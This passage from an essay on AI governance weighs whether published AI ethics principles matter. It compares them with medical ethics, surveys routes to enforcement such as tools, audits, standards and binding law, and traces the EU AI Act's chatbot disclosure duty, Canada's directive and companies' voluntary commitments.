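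Munn's more distinctive claim is that principles are dangerous because they use up money and expertise that could go to consulting the communities AI harms, or to auditing systems and checking their accuracy. He doesn't estimate how much they use up, and he assumes the resources would otherwise have gone to something better. A public relations department that spent a month on AI principles, for example, probably wouldn't have spent that month on audits instead.

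In a 2023 paper, *In defense of ethical guidelines*, Björn Lundgren, a philosopher then at Utrecht University, accused Munn of cherry-picking. He granted that many guidelines were vague, but pointed to one with more than 70 detailed requirements. One requires developers to balance a system's performance against how well people can explain its results, depending on its use. Accuracy may matter more in healthcare, for example, while the police need to be able to justify what they do. He argued that a guideline only has to make clear to non-ethicists whether a developer has met a requirement, and doesn't have to supply a technical design.

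Lundgren suggests defining contested concepts by borrowing a definition from existing law or applying the strictest one available. This could work well for privacy, but it does not help with the bank's software, because neither idea of fairness is a stricter version of the other. Lundgren discusses this kind of conflict too. He thinks the general principle can usefully stay open, since no single measure suits every situation, provided that the guideline makes developers choose a measure and disclose it. Loan applicants would then benefit from knowing how the bank had treated them. But disclosure doesn't show that the bank chose well, and it is little use to an applicant if every other bank has chosen the same measure. Lundgren concedes that it is not a perfect fix. Mittelstadt's point therefore still holds, because the choice of measure needs a justification that the shared principle cannot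 provide.

The two sides disagree less about enforcement than the titles of their papers suggest. Lundgren agrees that guidelines alone can't compel compliance, but sees enforcement as a job for standards bodies and legislators and doesn't consider its absence a defect in the guidelines. The IEEE's discussion document on ethical design, for instance, became the starting point for several technical standards. Mittelstadt could accept all of this, since he also wanted binding rules.

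Other defenders of principles stress their effect on professional culture. Medical students repeatedly hear "do no harm", which is too obvious to inform them and too broad to settle a hard question such as assisted suicide, but the repetition is supposed to shape how they think about their work. Respect for autonomy was less obvious when ethicists introduced it, because many doctors assumed they knew best. Under the same legal rule on consent, a doctor who has absorbed this principle makes sure that a patient understands an operation, while one who hasn't may just collect the signature. On this view, AI needs principles as well as binding rules, because people who don't believe in a rule will do the minimum.

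The ACM experiment is weak evidence against this defence, since spending a few minutes with a code is very different from years of professional training. The defence also fits the finding that codes work when they are part of an organisation's culture. It is less clear that publishing principles creates such a culture. Courts and licensing boards also pushed for change in medicine, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the principles.

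### Is medicine a fair comparison?

Lundgren described AI guidelines as being in their "methodological adolescence". Most were only about five years old when he wrote, while the American Medical Association's first code was 172 years old when Mittelstadt's article appeared. Medicine in 1847 would also have compared badly with medicine in 2019. But age accounts for only some of the differences. Even with more time, AI developers will still have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first in medicine, and the many trades that build AI may not become one profession.

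The history of medical ethics gives little support to the hope that principles will lead to law. In the United States, the abuses came first, then the National Research Act in 1974, then the ethical principles of the Belmont Report in 1978, and principlism took hold after that. Medical ethicists were therefore working out their four principles when a relevant statute was already in force. In AI ethics, by contrast, dozens of principles documents appeared before any general law on AI.

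For some purposes, manufacturing is a better comparison than medicine. Munn cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who regards AI as a manufactured product that auditors and legislators can deal with as they do other products. Car buyers need brakes that work and someone to sue if they don't, but they don't need the manufacturer to feel a doctor's loyalty towards them. If AI is more like a car than a course of treatment, the absence of fiduciary duties matters less than Mittelstadt thought. His test of success would then be too strict, because a law could protect people well without creating such duties. The lack of accountability would be just as serious whether AI is compared to medicine or manufacturing.

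### What agreement on principles is worth

Fjeld and Mittelstadt both deny that principles are enough, but they differ on the value of consensus. Fjeld and her co-authors found a consensus and hoped policymakers could build on it. Mittelstadt called high-level consensus encouraging, but he thought it hid deep political and moral disagreements that would surface only when people tried to apply the principles.

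## How a principle becomes an enforceable duty

The principle that people should know when they are talking to a machine becomes an enforceable duty once someone decides who must act, what counts as compliance, who checks it, and what happens after a breach. Few AI principles documents settle these questions. *Politics by Automatic Means?*, an article on AI ethics at work, describes an inventory of 173 sets of principles maintained by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The inventory includes 115 recommendations, 44 voluntary commitments and eight binding agreements.

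Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to fill the gaps:

| Route | Who must act | What counts as compliance | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open choices between conflicting principles | Whoever writes the rule | The priority chosen for that kind of case | Nobody in particular | Nothing |
| Tools for developers | Teams that choose to use them | Varies by tool | Usually the team itself | Nothing |
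| "Actionable Principles" | Governments that take them up | Left to later policy | Outsiders comment on the text | Nothing until a law follows |
| Audits | The organisation under audit | Criteria set beforehand | The auditor | Depends on who required the audit |
| Technical standards | Companies that adopt them | The standard's requirements | The company or a certifier | Little, unless a law relies on the standard |
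| Binding law | Whoever the law names | The legal requirement | A public authority | Orders and fines |

### Choosing between principles that conflict

A principle gives developers little help when it conflicts with another. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI ethicists concentrate on these conflicts, which they call tensions. One of their examples is a House of Lords committee's position that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. But some systems that can't give a full explanation diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors. A hospital that strictly followed the committee's rule couldn't use them, even if they would save lives.

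The paper identifies four central tensions. Using more personal data can improve public services but reduces privacy. Algorithms can make predictions more accurate overall while treating some groups unfairly. Personalised services may weaken solidarity among citizens, and automation that saves people time may erode skills they value.

Whittlestone and colleagues recommend different responses depending on why two values conflict. If more of one always means less of the other, someone has to choose between them. They think cost-benefit analysis can inform that choice but not settle it, because there are often value judgements hidden in the numbers, so they want wide public involvement. If the conflict comes from the limits of current technology, research may eventually deliver more of both values. In that case, society has to decide whether to accept the trade-off now or wait.

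Inspectors can check whether an explicit choice is being followed. Suppose a regulator decides that hospitals may use an unexplained diagnostic system if it has outperformed doctors in a trial and a doctor reviews every result. Inspectors could tell whether a hospital had broken that rule, but they would struggle to tell whether it had broken a principle of "explicability". The proposal doesn't specify who makes the choice or what happens to anyone who ignores it. The paper's answer is that principles need to end up in standards, codes and ultimately regulation.

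### Tools for developers

Even a developer who knows which value should take priority needs a way to build it into software. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 425 sources for tools that could help. It arranged the tools it found in a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring.

The tools clustered in the part of the grid for explaining a model's results at the testing stage. Many of these were statistical, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. The column for deployment was nearly empty, and few tools helped a team assess how its system affected individuals, let alone society. Most of the tools came with little guidance and took a lot of skill to use.

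Some tools can even help a company avoid responsibility. One example is the counterfactual explanation, an explainability tool that tells a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Morley and colleagues imagine a mortgage provider that turns down an applicant because of her gender. The provider could conceal the discrimination by telling her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with a much higher income.

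*Ethics as a Service* (2021), a follow-up by the same team, still found a significant gap between AI principles and the design of AI systems. By then, a shortage of tools was not the main problem. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* reviewed 17 articles from 2020 to 2023 on practical approaches to AI ethics, one of which examined 121 approaches. Barriers to adopting such approaches were one of the two main subjects of the 17 articles.

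Some of the barriers come from how companies work. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies that revolved around product launches. Their managers rewarded measurable results, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers depended on, and they took a personal risk when they raised a problem. A better tool would not remove these obstacles, but a legal deadline might, because a manager who can ignore an ethics adviser has more reason to listen when the company could be fined.

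### Principles written for governments

*Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) addresses governments instead of developers. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI and used the group's 2019 ethics guidelines as a case study. The paper makes three propositions about how to draft principles that governments will act on.

Drafters should begin with a landscape assessment, meaning a study of the technology, the existing law and what the public understands. As a cautionary example, Stix cites a task force on automated decisions that New York City set up under a 2017 bill. Critics thought its recommendations were weak, partly because it lacked the resources for this kind of groundwork.

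The second proposition is to involve a wide range of people and consult outsiders before, during and after drafting. The expert group sought comments on a draft, which few such groups do. After publishing the final text, it tested its assessment list, a set of questions for developers, through 50 day-long interviews with companies and two surveys. Finally, drafters should supply ways to carry out their principles, whether technical, such as testing methods, or organisational, such as a safe way for employees to report concerns.

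These are sensible habits, but one case can't show that they made the guidelines influential. The Commission had appointed the expert group and was already planning AI policy. A group with the same sponsor but worse methods might have had just as much effect. Stix acknowledges that clear changes in government policy traceable to AI principles "remain few and far between", and suggests it may have been too early to judge.

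### Audits and technical standards

An audit adds someone whose job is to look for failures. The auditor needs access to the system and criteria for judging it, and a bad result must have consequences.

A later New York City law shows how easily an audit requirement can go wrong. Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have those tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The law covers only tools that play a substantial part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law.

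Technical standards set out the criteria in detailed specifications, usually written by expert committees, that companies can adopt voluntarily. A standard can acquire legal force indirectly. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the EU AI Act. This means the authorities assume that the company has met the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it has not.

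This gives the committees a lot of influence. If the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a standard defines how to measure it, the committee has made part of the moral choice that Mittelstadt thought needed its own justification. The law also depends on the committees' timetable. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

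### One principle on its way into law

The Fjeld report lists "notification when interacting with an AI" among its principles. The Commission's expert group had already said in its 2019 guidelines that people have a right to know they are dealing with an AI system, but neither document obliged companies to tell them.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act now requires providers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with AI. The notice must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities, and it must arrive no later than the first interaction. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current wording.

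Suppose a software firm sells a customer service chatbot to a phone company, which puts it on its website. The software firm is the provider, and the phone company, as the organisation using the system, is the deployer. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* stresses that the duty to tell customers they are dealing with an AI system falls only on the provider, although the deployer may have to cooperate to make the notice work. The firm could have the chatbot say so at the start of every conversation. A sentence in the terms and conditions would probably not be enough, since few customers would see it before they started typing. If the phone company had commissioned the chatbot and launched it under its own name, it would be the provider.

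There are two exceptions. First, the firm needs no notice if, in context, the chatbot's nature would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This is open to argument, since a cartoon robot called HelpBot may be obvious to most customers but not to a child. The exception also becomes harder to rely on as chatbots sound more human. Second, the duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Police could use an undercover chatbot to catch fraudsters if the law allowed it, but a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.

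Which regulator checks depends on who built the underlying model. If the software firm used another company's model, a national market surveillance authority is responsible. If one company made both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally supervises them. The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

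A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, adds that the limit is the higher of the two. For a large company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The amendment also lets the AI Office demand documents, enter business premises and question staff. Before imposing a fine, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company can offer commitments to put things right. The Office can make those commitments binding and fine the company if it breaks them. A commitment may begin much like a sentence in a company's AI principles, but once it is binding, the company can't withdraw it at will. The Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, and must publish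 its decisions with the names of the parties.

The duty to notify people has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, explains that the amendment did not change this date. The amendment gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a different duty in Article 50, which requires providers to mark their systems' output as artificial in a machine-readable form.

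The penalties are available, but enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved guidelines on Article 50 less than two weeks before the duties began, but the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. By early November, the Commission's page for the final text, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered 23 of the 24 language versions, all but Romanian. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, has published its own explanation for providers. Elsewhere, delays in setting up national authorities, which led the EU to postpone the high-risk duties, could weaken this one too. Four months is also too short to judge how well chatbot providers comply.

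### Canada's earlier directive

Governments had begun to impose binding duties before the Fjeld report appeared. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had to comply by April 2020. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an impact assessment and publish the result. The directive requires safeguards that grow stricter with the likely impact, including notice that software is being used, an explanation of the decision and human involvement. People must also have a way to challenge the decision.

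Fjeld and her co-authors excluded the directive because it was regulation, which was reasonable in a study of principles. But their sample therefore can't show how far governments had already gone beyond principles. The directive binds only federal bodies, and the government deals with breaches mainly through internal management measures, so the directive has no equivalent of the EU's fines on companies.

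### Do principles feed the law?

The best evidence that principles can lead to law is the history of the AI Act. Stix reports that the Commission based the legal duties it first outlined for high-risk AI in 2020 on the seven key requirements in the expert group's guidelines. Several of these requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and data governance, have recognisable counterparts in the final Act. Recital 27, in the Act's preamble, lists all seven as non-binding principles and encourages developers to apply them where possible.

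The same recital also shows the limits of that influence. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, and this one recommends the seven principles as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Environmental well-being, one of the expert group's seven requirements, has no equivalent in the Act's mandatory requirements for high-risk systems. The Act leaves it largely to those codes, so it remains mostly voluntary even though some of the group's other guidelines became law.

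Article 50 can't be credited entirely to the guidelines, either. In 2018, a year before the expert group finished its work, California passed a law requiring some online bots to identify themselves. Legislators already knew of the idea, and the EU might have adopted it without any guidelines. Still, the Commission used its own experts' principles as material for legislation within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that principles only delay law.

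The Act fails Mittelstadt's test, which required a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and data subjects. It comes closer to a unified framework, although the 2026 amendment moved AI in machinery largely into separate product rules. It falls well short on fiduciary duties. The phone company's chatbot has to identify itself as AI, but the Act doesn't oblige the provider to put customers' interests before its own. The chatbot may still recommend the most expensive contract, subject to consumer law and the Act's ban on harmful manipulation.

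### What happens to promises without a regulator

Google, by contrast, withdrew a commitment from its AI principles, which are also among the Fjeld report's 36 documents. In 2018 the company had listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, two senior executives pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

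Whittlestone and colleagues had cited industry pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons as an example of a principle specific enough to hold people to account. Google's pledge was specific enough for journalists to notice its removal, which would have been harder with a promise to benefit humanity. But no authority could make Google keep the pledge. It may still have influenced the company's decisions for the seven years it lasted, and its removal alone doesn't show that Google would have built weapons without it.

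Laws can change too. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge about AI, but since the 2026 amendment they need only take measures to support it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to that change and publish it, while Google could rewrite its principles alone.

Voluntary commitments have also had mixed results at other companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Their average score on that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero.

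The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security and no published account of it would get zero. The low scores are therefore firmer evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises. The study also doesn't compare these companies with others that made no commitments, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. But the public can't put much pressure on companies that break their commitments if it can't tell which ones have. Congress has yet to provide a federal regulator that could find out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that none of the three major bills to regulate the most advanced AI had become law.
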